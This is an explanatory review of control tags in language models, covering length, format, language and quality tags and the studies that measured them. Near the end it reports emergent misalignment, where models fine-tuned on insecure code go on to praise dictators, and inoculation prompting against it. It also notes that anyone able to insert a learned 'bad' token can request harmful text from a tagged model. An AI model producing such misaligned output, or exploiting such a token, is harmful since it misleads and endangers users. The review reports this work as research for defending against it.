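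Length control was weaker outside maths, the only subject used in this training. On general knowledge questions, the largest length errors came with long budgets, probably because there was little left to reason about. The exact version solved about 1% fewer maths problems than a comparable model trained without length targets, while the maximum version matched that model. Training longer to make output lengths more precise slightly reduced accuracy at the longest budgets.

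### The word-limit test in *Treasure Hunt*

D'souza and colleagues labeled lengths as "concise" (under 300 tokens), "medium" (300 to 1,000) or "long" (more than 1,000). They also used exact counts of tokens, sentences and paragraphs.

These tags were tested on AlpacaEval-LI, a benchmark of 802 ordinary requests, each with a word limit, from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). The limit is the length of the shortest answer that three strong models of the time gave to the same request without a limit, so it is fairly tight. An answer violates the limit if it is even one word too long.

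| Model | What the prompt contained | Violations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged | Written limit | 36.58% | 14.36% |
| Tagged, inferred tags | Written limit | 24.74% | 19.48% |
| Tagged, fixed length tag | Length tag instead of the written limit | 1.25% | 21.22% |
| Tagged, fixed length and domain tags | Both tags instead of the written limit | 1.87% | 24.72% |
| Tagged, tags from a second model | Written limit plus tags from Command A | 0.75% | 21.85% |

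The drop from 24.74% to 1.25% is the best evidence here that the length tag works as a control, since the model stayed the same. It also suggests that the tagged model could keep an answer short when it had the right tag, but on its own often failed to turn a phrase such as "199 words or less" into that tag.

Command A, a larger model from Cohere, did this conversion well. It read each request and added every tag that seemed relevant, which could include domain and task tags as well as length. This improved on a fixed tag by only about four answers out of 802, so a service that already knows the limit might as well write the tag itself and avoid the extra call.

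D'souza and colleagues added the domain tag to see how tags interact. They suspected that domains differ in typical length, with legal text longer than conversation, for example. The domain tag raised the win rate by 3.5 points and caused only about five more violations, so it didn't seriously interfere with the length tag. But Command A could also add domain tags, and its win rate was lower, so the 3.5-point gain may be partly due to chance.

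The win rates are also hard to interpret because it is unclear whether answers that broke the length limit lost automatically, as they do in the original benchmark. GPT-4o compared the answers with the benchmark's reference answers, and D'souza and colleagues refer to judging "valid samples" without making clear whether they kept that rule. If they did, the untagged model won about 23% of the comparisons in which it respected the limit, and the model with a fixed length tag won about 21%. The whole improvement from 14.36% to 21.22% could then come from fewer automatic losses, with no improvement in the writing.

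The untagged model was also a weak starting point, because none of its training prompts contained a length limit. Llama 3 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, broke the limit in only 7.0% of cases with the plain instruction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reduced this to 3.1% without tags by training the model on pairs of answers in which the normally preferred answer became the worse one if it exceeded a stated limit. A tag can therefore do slightly better than good training on written limits, but most of the fall from 36.58% was possible without one.

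### A limit is not a target

AlpacaEval-LI penalises answers for being too long but never for being too short, so a ten-word answer passes a limit of 199 words. This is fine if the user wants a maximum, but it doesn't test whether a model can write 199 words.

Suppose a length tag contains the number 200 and a model writes answers of 100, 190 and 205 words. If 200 is a limit, only the last answer fails, so the violation rate is 33%. If 200 is a target, the answers miss by 50%, 5% and 2.5%, an average of 19%, and the last answer is the best of the three.

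The tagged model also benefited from a mismatch in units. In an example from D'souza and colleagues, a limit of "199 words or less" became a tag for 199 tokens. They counted tokens with spaCy, a text-processing library that treats each punctuation mark as a separate token, but the benchmark's word count excludes punctuation. If one token in eight were punctuation, an answer of 199 tokens would have only about 174 words, and the model could overshoot its tag by 14% and still pass. Command A's instructions had the same slack because they treated word counts and token counts as the same thing.

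The 1.25% figure therefore shows that the tag reliably keeps answers under a limit, but not that it controls length exactly. D'souza and colleagues didn't report how far the answers were from the number in the tag. Testing that would require matching the units and measuring the absolute error on both sides of that number.

### Outside the training data

Yuan and colleagues used a two-sided measure, and tags performed poorly on it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the published code and data from *Ruler* and confirmed that this improved its results on *Ruler*'s own test. Then they tested it on four other kinds of writing, using the length of a reference answer as the exact target.

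The table shows the average error as a percentage of the target length. The middle column is the same base model without tag training. It planned its answer, then wrote several versions, and the researchers kept the one closest to the target. The last column is MarkerGen, the researchers' own method.

| Type of text | Ruler training | Planning, closest of several | MarkerGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 78.2% | 15.1% | 3.4% |
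| Stories | 68.2% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| Answers to factual questions | 44.9% | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| Essays and role play | 66.2% | 21.9% | 6.0% |

Some of the error was unavoidable with only nine tags. A target of 225 words, for example, lies halfway between the tags for 150 and 300, so either tag would be off by a third. No target between 30 and 800 words has a larger unavoidable error, so coarse tags alone can't explain average errors of 45% to 78%. The tag-trained model's writing also scored lower on quality than the planning method's on three of the four tests.

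This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to train length tags once and use them for every task. L1 had a milder form of the same problem outside maths. Song and colleagues mostly trained and tested on the same kind of text, although they report that 50 additional examples were enough to extend their method to other tasks. D'souza and colleagues trained on many kinds of examples, so the general requests in AlpacaEval-LI were probably closer to what their model had seen in training.

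MarkerGen needs no training. While the model writes, an outside program counts the words and inserts the running total at shorter and shorter intervals. For a 200-word text, it inserts the total after 100, 150 and 175 words, and so on. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model keep its own count at fixed intervals, its error was at least 15%, compared with less than 6% when the program counted. Hansel doesn't need such a program because training teaches the model where to put the marks.

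Exact length and quality traded off slightly. When the Qwen model wrote its answer directly with these notes, it missed the target length by 2.7% and scored 4.28 out of 5 for quality. When it first wrote freely and then revised the text to the right length, the error was 4.5% and the score 4.54. MarkerGen inserts text during generation, so it only suits models whose generation process the developer can control.

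### How far plain instructions go

A developer should check whether a written request is enough before building a length tag. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests in English and Chinese for lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). Each request came in three versions, asking for exactly, at most, or at least the given length.

For exact requests, an answer that misses the requested length by a fraction d scores 100 · e^(−5d) if it is too short and 100 · e^(−2d) if it is too long. An answer that is 10% short therefore scores 61, and one that is 10% long scores 82. The other two kinds of request have similar scales.

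| Model | Average miss, exact requests | Exact | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

The models that kept to a maximum length almost perfectly were poor at hitting an exact length, so a low violation rate is weak evidence of exact control. Most models did reasonably well on short texts and much worse on long ones. The reasoning model o3-mini was the most accurate, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models can adjust the length during their intermediate steps.

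GPT-4o scored 97 for maximum lengths on LIFEBench but broke 39% of the limits on AlpacaEval-LI, probably because the tests differ in two ways. Many of LIFEBench's limits are far longer than a normal answer, while AlpacaEval-LI's are tight. LIFEBench also lowers the score gradually as the overshoot grows, whereas AlpacaEval-LI counts even one extra word as a failure.

The newest models in LIFEBench date from spring 2025, so today's strongest models may be considerably better. More recent evidence comes from small models. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, describes precise length control as a persistent challenge. The researchers rewarded each model for coming close to a requested length and had it practise counting the words in its own answers. Scores on three length benchmarks rose by about 21 points on average, while general ability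 fell by 1.5 points. The method beat the strongest version trained with reinforcement learning alone by 4.6 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the reward and a smaller part from the counting practice.

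## Domain, format and language tags

The effect of a language tag is easy to check, because a program can detect the language of most texts. The effect of a domain or format tag is harder to check, because whether a text reads like a blog, for example, is partly a matter of taste. Translation researchers have measured how often language tags fail, but most of the evidence on domain and format tags consists of sample outputs and indirect scores.

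### Steering with a web address

Gao and colleagues, who put website addresses before their training documents, also tested whether giving an address at inference changes a model's answers. Without an address, their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA. The score rose to 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and fell to 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. On three other tests, the Fact Monster address raised scores by 1.1 to 4.0 points, and the 4chan address lowered them by 0.6 to 2.9.

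Any model might respond to a familiar web address, since ordinary web text mentions many of them. Gao and colleagues tested this with the invented addresses that had raised their model's average test score by 0.5 points. The same addresses raised the average score of a model with standard training by only 0.1 points. The difference in training therefore seems to account for most of the effect, although a gain of half a point is small.

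They also sampled 4,096 texts without a prompt and rated them with a toxicity classifier. Adding Wikipedia's address made both models' text less toxic, especially that of the model trained on addresses. With the address, that model's text was several times less toxic than the standard model's text without it. This is useful but indirect evidence of control, because a text can be harmless without resembling a Wikipedia article.

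### One prompt under different tags

Fan and colleagues tested tags that name a topic and a format. They used classifiers to sort the training documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, where "format" means a genre such as a news article or a personal blog. The table gives paraphrases of one model's continuations of "Paris is known for".

| Topic tag | Format tag | What the continuation was about |
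|---|---|---|
| Finance and business | Knowledge article | Economic prosperity and high-tech industry |
| Education and jobs | Knowledge article | Universities and how France checks their quality |
| Crime and law | Knowledge article | Violence and harassment in LGBTQ+ neighbourhoods |
| Entertainment | Knowledge article | Musical traditions and composers |
| Entertainment | News article | Music history, with the dates of the composer Jules Massenet |
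| Entertainment | Personal blog | The music scene, with warm praise for Charles Dutoit |
| Entertainment | Spam or ads | Musical tradition and the city's "many wonderful fairs" |

The topic tags clearly changed the subject. The format tags had a subtler effect, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, and it would be hard to guess the "personal blog" tag from the text alone. Web addresses changed both subject and tone. Given the address of a medical news site, the model wrote about medical discoveries and falsely credited Paris with discovering insulin and X-rays. Given Reddit's address, it wrote a chatty passage that mentioned Reddit.

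These examples don't show ordinary use of a tag, because Fan and colleagues amplified its influence. At each step, they ran the model with and without the tag and combined the two results:

s(w) = s(w | no tag) + γ · [s(w | tag) − s(w | no tag)]

Here s(w) is the score of a possible next token w, before the model converts the scores to probabilities. A γ of 0 removes the tag's effect, 1 leaves it unchanged, and higher values strengthen it. For example, if the tag makes a token four times as likely, a γ of 1.5 makes it 4^1.5 = 8 times as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

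Amplifying tags too much can distort the content. Fan and colleagues had a model continue "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with tags for fashion and personal blogs. At γ = 1, the reason given was that his killers feared his power, and the text then moved on to Roman clothing. At γ = 2, the reason given was his taste in makeup, and at γ = 4, it was that he had worn too much jewellery.

In a larger test, GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The tags named each prompt's subject and the "knowledge article" format, and the amplified version used γ = 1.5.

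| Prompts | Model's training | No tag | Ordinary tag | Amplified tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | With topic and format tags | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| Health | Standard | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| History | With topic and format tags | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |
| History | Standard | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |

For the model trained with tags, ordinary use made almost no difference, while amplification added 1.1 points on health and 1.8 on history. But the ratings were for coherence, correctness, plausibility and relevance, so they don't measure how often the model followed the tag. A health tag on a health prompt is also the easy case, because the tag matches the prompt. The Paris examples are closer to what a user would want from a topic tag, but Fan and colleagues did not count how often such changes succeed.

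### Faster training is a separate effect

A tag can speed up training without being useful for steering, and vice versa. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, web addresses sped up training, while topic and format tags did not. But when the researchers added suitable tags to the benchmark prompts, the average score of the model trained with topic and format tags rose from 46.7 to 47.5. The model trained with web addresses gained slightly less, from 47.8 to 48.3. A developer who tested only untagged prompts might have dismissed the topic and format tags as useless.

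Gao and colleagues replaced website names with random strings, which helped training as much as the real names did. But a user couldn't steer the model with a newly invented string, because a new tag value works only if the model has learned what its words mean.

In November 2025, *Beyond URLs* followed up on this work with the same dataset and the same kind of 1.5-billion-parameter model. It compared coarse labels with finer ones. The coarse quality label had three values, while the fine one was a two-digit score. The coarse topic and format labels came from the 24 categories of each kind, while a language model wrote the fine ones in its own words, such as "quantum physics, research paper". The paper also tested putting the labels after the text instead of before it.

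The table shows the average scores on nine tests without tags in the prompts. The standard model scored 46.7.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |

Only the fine-grained labels helped when placed before the text. The model needed 60 billion tokens with web addresses or fine-grained quality scores to match the standard model's result after 100 billion. It needed 80 billion with fine-grained topics and formats, and the same number with the best labels placed after the text. Combining two helpful labels gave no further benefit.

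These savings sound larger than the score differences, which were at most one point, and they leave out the compute used for labelling. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of language model to write a short topic for each of their documents. This took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model, while web addresses don't require this extra compute.

A control tag has to come before the text it is meant to steer, because the model has already written the text when it reaches a label at the end. A label at the end can still help training, perhaps about as much as a tag at the start, because the model has to work out the topic or quality of what it has read.

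*Beyond URLs* also tested which part of a web address matters. The model paid most attention to the opening "https://", which carries no information about the page, and training with only that part gave no benefit. Training with only the site name gave a score of 47.2, and with only the rest of the address 46.9, compared with 47.7 for the full address. The part after the site name often summarises the page, so the model can copy words from it. This copying made the training loss fall almost as fast as with the full address, but test results barely improved. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything useful from a tag.

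The researchers trained probes to predict a document's topic, quality or author from the model's activations. Fine labels before the text made the topic slightly easier to predict than coarse ones did. Compared with coarse quality scores, fine scores after the text made quality about as easy or slightly easier to predict, but made topic harder to predict. The researchers suspect that training focused too much on predicting the exact score, which might explain why the coarse score worked better in that position. A probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it in its answers or that a user could control it with a tag.

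### Format as genre and format as syntax

A "JSON" tag is stricter than a "personal blog" tag, because a single missing bracket can make the output unusable for another program. D'souza and colleagues never tested their format tags as controls, and Fan and colleagues' formats were all genres. Their experiments therefore don't show how often a model follows a trained JSON, table or Markdown tag, or whether such a tag works better or worse than a written instruction. The nearest comparison comes from Radevski and colleagues' soft prompts, which did worse than written instructions once JSON was one of four simultaneous requests.

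Unlike tags and instructions, constrained decoding uses a program that, as the model writes, tracks which tokens the format's grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. After the opening brace of a JSON object, for instance, the grammar allows only a quotation mark, a closing brace or white space. The result is always valid JSON unless the output is cut off, though its values may still be wrong.

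A tag only makes the right format more likely, so constrained decoding is the better choice when another program has to read the output. A tag might still be useful alongside it. If the tag already makes JSON likely, the decoder will rarely have to exclude the model's top-ranked token, which probably improves the content.

Constrained decoding is less useful for looser formats. Almost any text is valid Markdown, so a grammar can't make a model use headings or lists where they would help. No grammar can describe a good news article either. For these formats, developers can realistically choose between a tag and an instruction, and they would have to test both.

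### How a language tag works in translation

Researchers have measured the effects of language tags the longest, mostly before 2025 and in small models built only for translation. Following Johnson and colleagues, developers add a token for the target language to the input. Many of these models have an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to write the translation.

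Training data for translation models often pairs each language only with English. A model might learn to translate French to English and English to German without ever seeing French to German. If a user then asks for that pair, the model may write in the wrong language, even though the German tag appeared in its training data. Researchers call this off-target translation.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model on English paired with ten other languages, then tested it on all 90 unseen pairs. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language, rising to 95% for Turkish to Gujarati. In one example, a French sentence had a German tag, but the model translated it into fluent English.

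About 77% of the wrong-language outputs were in English, and another 15% were copies of the input. English was the most common because every French sentence in this training data has an English tag and an English translation, so the tag adds nothing to what the model can infer from the French. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly by using the tag only when the input is English and writing English otherwise.

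The model did better than this rule on most unseen pairs, so some of what it learned about the tags from English inputs carried over to other languages. Between two languages with little training data, 50% of translations were in the wrong language, but the rate was still 27% between two languages with plenty, so lack of data was only part of the problem.

Chen and colleagues found another cause in the vocabulary. Languages often share tokens, so an output token may not show which language the model is writing. Giving each language its own output tokens reduced the error rate from 29% to 5% but enlarged the model from 308 million to 515 million parameters. Splitting only the most widely shared tokens reduced the rate to 8% without enlarging the vocabulary. When the input tokens were separate too, the rate rose to 84%. Chen and colleagues think the model then linked each input language directly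 to an output language and ignored the tag.

### Where the language tag should stand

The position of a language tag can make a very large difference when a model translates between language pairs it wasn't trained on, even if it makes little difference on familiar pairs. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, compared four tag arrangements in encoder-decoder models. The table gives the results on IWSLT17, a dataset with four languages. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one, so higher is better.

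| Position of the tags | BLEU, trained pairs | BLEU, unseen pairs | Wrong language, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target tag before the source text | 32.3 | 16.0 | 9.2% |
| Target tag before the translation | 32.4 | 10.4 | 29.5% |
| Source tag before the source text, target tag before the translation | 32.4 | 7.7 | 48.9% |
| Both tags before the source text | 32.6 | 2.0 | 94.1% |

The last arrangement almost always failed on untrained pairs, but a developer who tested only trained pairs would have chosen it. A tag for the source language probably makes the shortcut easier to learn, because it marks the inputs that always lead to English. More data solved part of the problem. On Europarl, which has over ten times as many sentences per pair, a lone target tag in either position gave about 1% wrong-language output, but the rate was still 80% with both tags before the source text.

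Wu and colleagues also examined the model's attention as it translated a Russian sentence into Italian. With the target tag before the source text, the model attended to it throughout the translation. With the tag before the translation, attention to it faded after a few words. This evidence comes from only one sentence, but *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) describes a related weakness. The tag controlled the language as long as the translation so far was in the right language, but lost its effect once wrong-language words appeared, so a mistake in the first few words can spoil the rest of the translation.

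Most current language models have only a decoder, which reads the source text and writes the answer in one sequence, so the best tag position may be different for them. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Language Transfer Capability of Decoder-only Architecture in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, confirmed Wu and colleagues' recommendation for encoder-decoder models. But in decoder-only models, a target tag at the start of the translation worked better on language pairs not seen in training, while a tag before the source text also had benefits on trained pairs. A tag just before the answer, as D'souza and colleagues used, is therefore worth testing in a chat model, though the translation experiments used much smaller models.

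### Making the language tag harder to ignore

A single tag's effect can also weaken in a long sentence. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) addresses this by inserting about one copy of the language token for each source token. These copies gather the source sentence's meaning, and the model generates the translation by attending only to them and to the words it has already generated.

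The models were trained on 80 language pairs, all with English, and tested on 1,640. In decoder-only models, the method reduced wrong-language output from 22.2% to 4.65% with 12 layers and from 19.0% to 3.65% with 24. The paper's introduction gives a larger drop, from 26.69% to 3.65%, but the 26.69% comes from an encoder-decoder model. The like-for-like result is still very good, and quality on trained pairs hardly changed. But the method changes which tokens the model can attend to, so repeating a tag in the training text might not work as well.

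Other remedies make the tag more informative by changing the training data. Developers can machine-translate text to create examples for the missing pairs, as Chai and colleagues did with counterfactual headlines, but Chen and colleagues note that this requires more training and can hurt the original pairs. *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (2021) instead adds a task in which the model repairs a damaged sentence in its own language. A German input can then lead to either German or English, so the model needs the tag to determine the output language. With this task added, a model whose only translation pairs were German to English and English to French scored 31.1 BLEU on German to French. Unlikelihood tuning pairs correct translations with the wrong language tag and trains the model to make those combinations less likely.

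If retraining isn't possible, a developer can steer the output language during generation. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) uses a language detector to guide the search for a translation. This suits the problem well because almost all the errors reported in the paper were either in English or copied from the source, and a detector can usually recognise both.

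### Wrong-language output in newer systems

General language models usually get the target language from a written request, which can also fail. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) found that heavy errors in the prompt's English made every tested model use the requested language less often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025), the model LlaMAX failed to produce the requested language for more than 99% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Turkish and Japanese. Both results involve written instructions, so they don't show how well a trained tag would have worked in the same models.

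Language tokens are also still used as components of larger systems. *Language on Demand, Knowledge at Core* (2026) describes a system in which Llama 3 8B writes an answer in English and the decoder of a translation model then produces that answer in another language. A target-language token selects the output language.

Automatic quality scores are a poor test of whether a translation is in the right language. For *In the Blind* (2026), Kanojia, Lo and colleagues translated 3,277 documents with seven models, including GPT-5.5, and used automatic quality measures to choose the best version of each. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen versions as being in the wrong language. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. These figures are not the models' error rates, because the quality measures picked the outputs, but they show that such measures can give the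 top score to fluent text in the wrong language.

Adding a penalty for the wrong language to the selection removed all 154 flagged documents, but nine of them were correct Indonesian that the detector had mistaken for Malay. When languages are closely related, someone who reads them should check a sample of the flagged outputs.

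## Tags for quality and for unwanted behaviour

A program can identify an answer's language or count its words, but no comparable test shows whether the answer is good. Developers therefore grade their training answers with a reward model, a classifier or human ratings, and use the grade as a tag. A user who sets the top grade gets text that resembles the highly graded answers. How much better that text is depends on the grader and on the answers in the training data.

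### What the top grade changes

Write "high" for the top grade. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, high) = p(y | x) · p(high | x, y) / p(high | x)

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every answer to a prompt, so p(y | x, high) is proportional to p(y | x) · p(high | x, y). The first factor is how often answer y follows prompt x in the training data, and the second is the probability that the labeller gives this answer the top grade. An ideal model given the "high" tag therefore reweights the answers in its training data, and an answer that never occurs there keeps a probability of zero.

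Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the labeller gives the top grade to a quarter of all answers to a question:

| Answer | Share without a tag | Chance of the top grade | Share with the "high" tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 90% | 36% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Poor | 40% | 2.5% | 4% |

Careful answers become 3.6 times as common, but most answers are still ordinary because the data contains so many of them and the labeller sometimes grades them highly.

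If the grade depends only on the answer, each answer is either always in the top quarter or never in it. The tag then makes every top answer four times as likely and gives the others zero probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tagged and untagged distributions is the average of ln [p(y | x, high) / p(y | x)] under the tagged one. That ratio is always 4, so the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. In the table, where the labeller is inconsistent, the divergence is only 0.48 nats.

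An ideal quality tag produces the same distribution of answers as sampling from an untagged model until the labeller gives an answer the top grade. If a quarter of the untagged model's answers get that grade, this sampling takes four draws on average, while the tagged model needs only one. The tag then can't make any answer more than four times as likely, so its effect is fairly modest if good answers are rare.

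### Easy prompts and good answers

The calculation assumes that a quarter of the answers to each prompt get the top grade. If developers instead rank the answers to all prompts together, the share varies by prompt. Suppose 95% of the answers to a simple factual question get the top grade, but only 2% of the answers to a difficult proof do. The tag then moves the distribution by −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats for the factual question and −ln 0.02 = 3.9 nats for the proof.

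The tag adds almost no information for the factual question, so training does little to make the model use it. It would be very informative for the proof, but the training data contains hardly any examples of that kind. Much of what the model learns about "high" may therefore be that it goes with easy questions.

Developers can avoid this by collecting several answers to each prompt and ranking them against each other. The top grade then means "better than the other answers to this question", although the best of four attempts at a proof may still be wrong. D'souza and colleagues used a partial version of this remedy when they calculated the quarters separately for each language.

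The other problem is that a quality tag shows only how well a text scores with a particular labeller. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, the top grade partly means "long". A fair test therefore needs a judge other than the labeller, which the quality test in *Treasure Hunt* didn't have.

### Grading the model's own answers

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used reward tags to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce less toxic text. Their method repeats three steps:

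1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a reward function scores each continuation. For toxicity, this was Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is.
2. A program sorts all the continuations collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own tag.
3. The model trains on all five groups with their tags. A penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original model. In the next round, it generates new text with the top tag.

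The toxicity column below gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DExperts changes the word probabilities during generation. Perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, is a rough guide to fluency.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |
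| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

The human ratings are important because Perspective scores were used both to assign the tags and to measure the results. People rated Quark's text as less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. When Quark was compared with PPO, each method's text was rated less toxic 12% of the time, so the ratings did not show the small advantage Quark had in the automatic scores on these prompts. On story prompts from another dataset, people rated Quark's text as less toxic than PPO's in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%.

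Lu and colleagues also trained models to write with positive or negative sentiment. With the top tag for positive text, 95% of continuations were positive after a neutral prompt, but only 47% after a negative one. For the original model, the figures were 50% and 0%. Even after training on its own graded text, the model still followed the prompt rather than the tag about half the time when they conflicted.

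The most useful results for someone building such tags come from versions with a part of the method changed:

| Source of new text | Training text | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model with the top tag | All groups, with tags | 3.5% | 12.7 |
| Current model with the top tag | Top group only | 1.4% | 21.9 |
| Original model | All groups, with tags | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| Current model without tags | Top group only | 14.6% | 14.2 |

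Training only on the top group reduced toxicity further but made the writing worse and much more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of texts. The texts in the lower groups seem to help the model learn ordinary language, and their tags keep the model from imitating them when a user sets the top tag.

Using more groups also lowered toxicity but slightly reduced fluency. This fits the derivation, since the top group of K equal groups moves the ideal distribution by ln K nats.

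### Several grades at once

A single grade combines properties that users may want to set separately. SteerLM, which Nvidia researchers published in 2023, gives each answer several numerical grades, for attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The researchers first trained a model on human ratings to predict these grades, then used it to label a larger set of conversations. They fine-tuned a language model with the grades written in the prompt. Finally, they had this model generate answers at high quality settings, graded those answers and trained on them too.

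The same reweighting applies to several rewards:

p(y | x, high₁, high₂) ∝ p(y | x) · p(high₁, high₂ | x, y)

If two grades are independent, only one answer in 16 is in the top quarter for both, and the pair of tags moves the distribution by ln 16 = 2.77 nats. If the grades conflict, as detail and brevity often do, such answers are even rarer. A user interface with a separate slider for each reward can therefore let users choose many combinations that were rare in the training data.

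### Asking for a score above the data

The derivation doesn't show that asking for a higher score than any in the training data will produce a better answer. If the best answer in the data scored 8 out of 10 and a user asks for 10, both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule are zero, and the training loss doesn't determine what the model should write. If each score has its own token, the token for 10 has never been trained. If the scores are written as numbers, the model might continue the improvement from 7 to 8, but it could equally write something strange.

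Even a score that occurs in the data can mislead when luck affects the result. Suppose that half the players in a dataset keep their $10 and half bet it on a 1% chance of winning $100. Every player who ended with $100 made the bet, so a model that learns from these records will bet whenever its tag specifies $100, and will end with $1 on average. An inconsistent labeller has a similar effect in text generation, because some texts get the highest scores by mistake.

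Researchers call the general approach return-conditioned learning, where the return is the total reward from a sequence of actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that a model trained this way achieves the requested return, but their proof requires nearly deterministic outcomes and enough training examples with that return. They also showed that the approach can fail to combine the good first half of one sequence with the good second half of another, which other reinforcement learning methods can do.

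Quark gets past the limits of its original data by adding new data. Each round starts from the previous round's best text, so the top group becomes less toxic over time. Without this step, toxicity stayed far higher. To get answers better than any in the data, a developer should expect to generate new ones, grade them and train again, because setting a higher number at inference won't achieve this.

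### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

A grade can also mark text that the model should learn from but not produce. For example, a rude forum post may contain correct facts that would be lost if a filter removed the post.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues labelled training data with a "good" and a "bad" token. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of text or code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and they put the matching token directly before it. "Bad" meant toxic language in one experiment, personal information in another, and violations of a Python style guide in a third. At inference, they started the text with the "good" token.

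Text generated without a prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with the tags, about 13 times lower. The same scorer labelled the training text and produced these scores. The tagged models did about as well as standard ones on general benchmarks. Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, probably because many documents mix good and bad sentences, so a single label is often wrong for part of the document.

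In theory, a model trained with perfect tags and one trained on perfectly filtered data would both produce the distribution of good text. The advantage of tags must therefore come from what the model learns from the text that a filter would remove. Korbak and colleagues found that tags gave the best balance between low toxicity and similarity to GPT-3, which they used as a measure of general ability. Filtering did better than tags only at reducing violations of the Python style guide.

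Models trained with the tags throughout pretraining wrote much less offensive text than models trained with them only in fine-tuning, after learning to imitate all of their pretraining text.

Korbak and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that provoke bad text, with each round building on the most successful prompts so far. The tagged models produced up to ten times less undesirable text than standard ones, but they are still not safe against a determined attacker. They have also learned what follows the "bad" token, so anyone who can insert that token can request such text directly.

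The model can write the token too, since it learned to predict a label before every sentence. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, the researchers set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation for toxicity and personal information, so only the label at the start remained. For code, they blocked only "bad", so the model could write a new "good" label before each line. For public releases, Lu and colleagues also suggest erasing the learned vectors of the low-reward tags, which they expect to make bad text rarer but not impossible.

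Tags can also mark harmful content. According to Castillo and colleagues, Maini and colleagues (2025) combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rewritten versions of harmful text, and training data about refusing requests. A developer can't attribute the safety of a model trained with all these methods to the tags without comparing it to a model trained the same way but without them.

### Naming a trait only during training

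In inoculation prompting, developers add a sentence requesting an unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leave it out at inference. They hope the model will link the trait to the sentence and not show it when the sentence is absent. This differs from most tags, where a failure to carry over to untagged prompts is a defect.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", and the model was then asked other questions without that sentence, it answered in English, often in capitals. When the training prompts mentioned the capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal letters.

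The results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, depended heavily on the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, the model wrote capitalised English in 35% of answers when told that it was a helpful assistant, and in 75% when also told to be concise.

The main safety application is reducing emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to praise dictators. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to such training data. The models still wrote insecure code afterwards, but they rarely gave harmful answers to general questions. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt had a similar effect in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, reducing misaligned answers from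 about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

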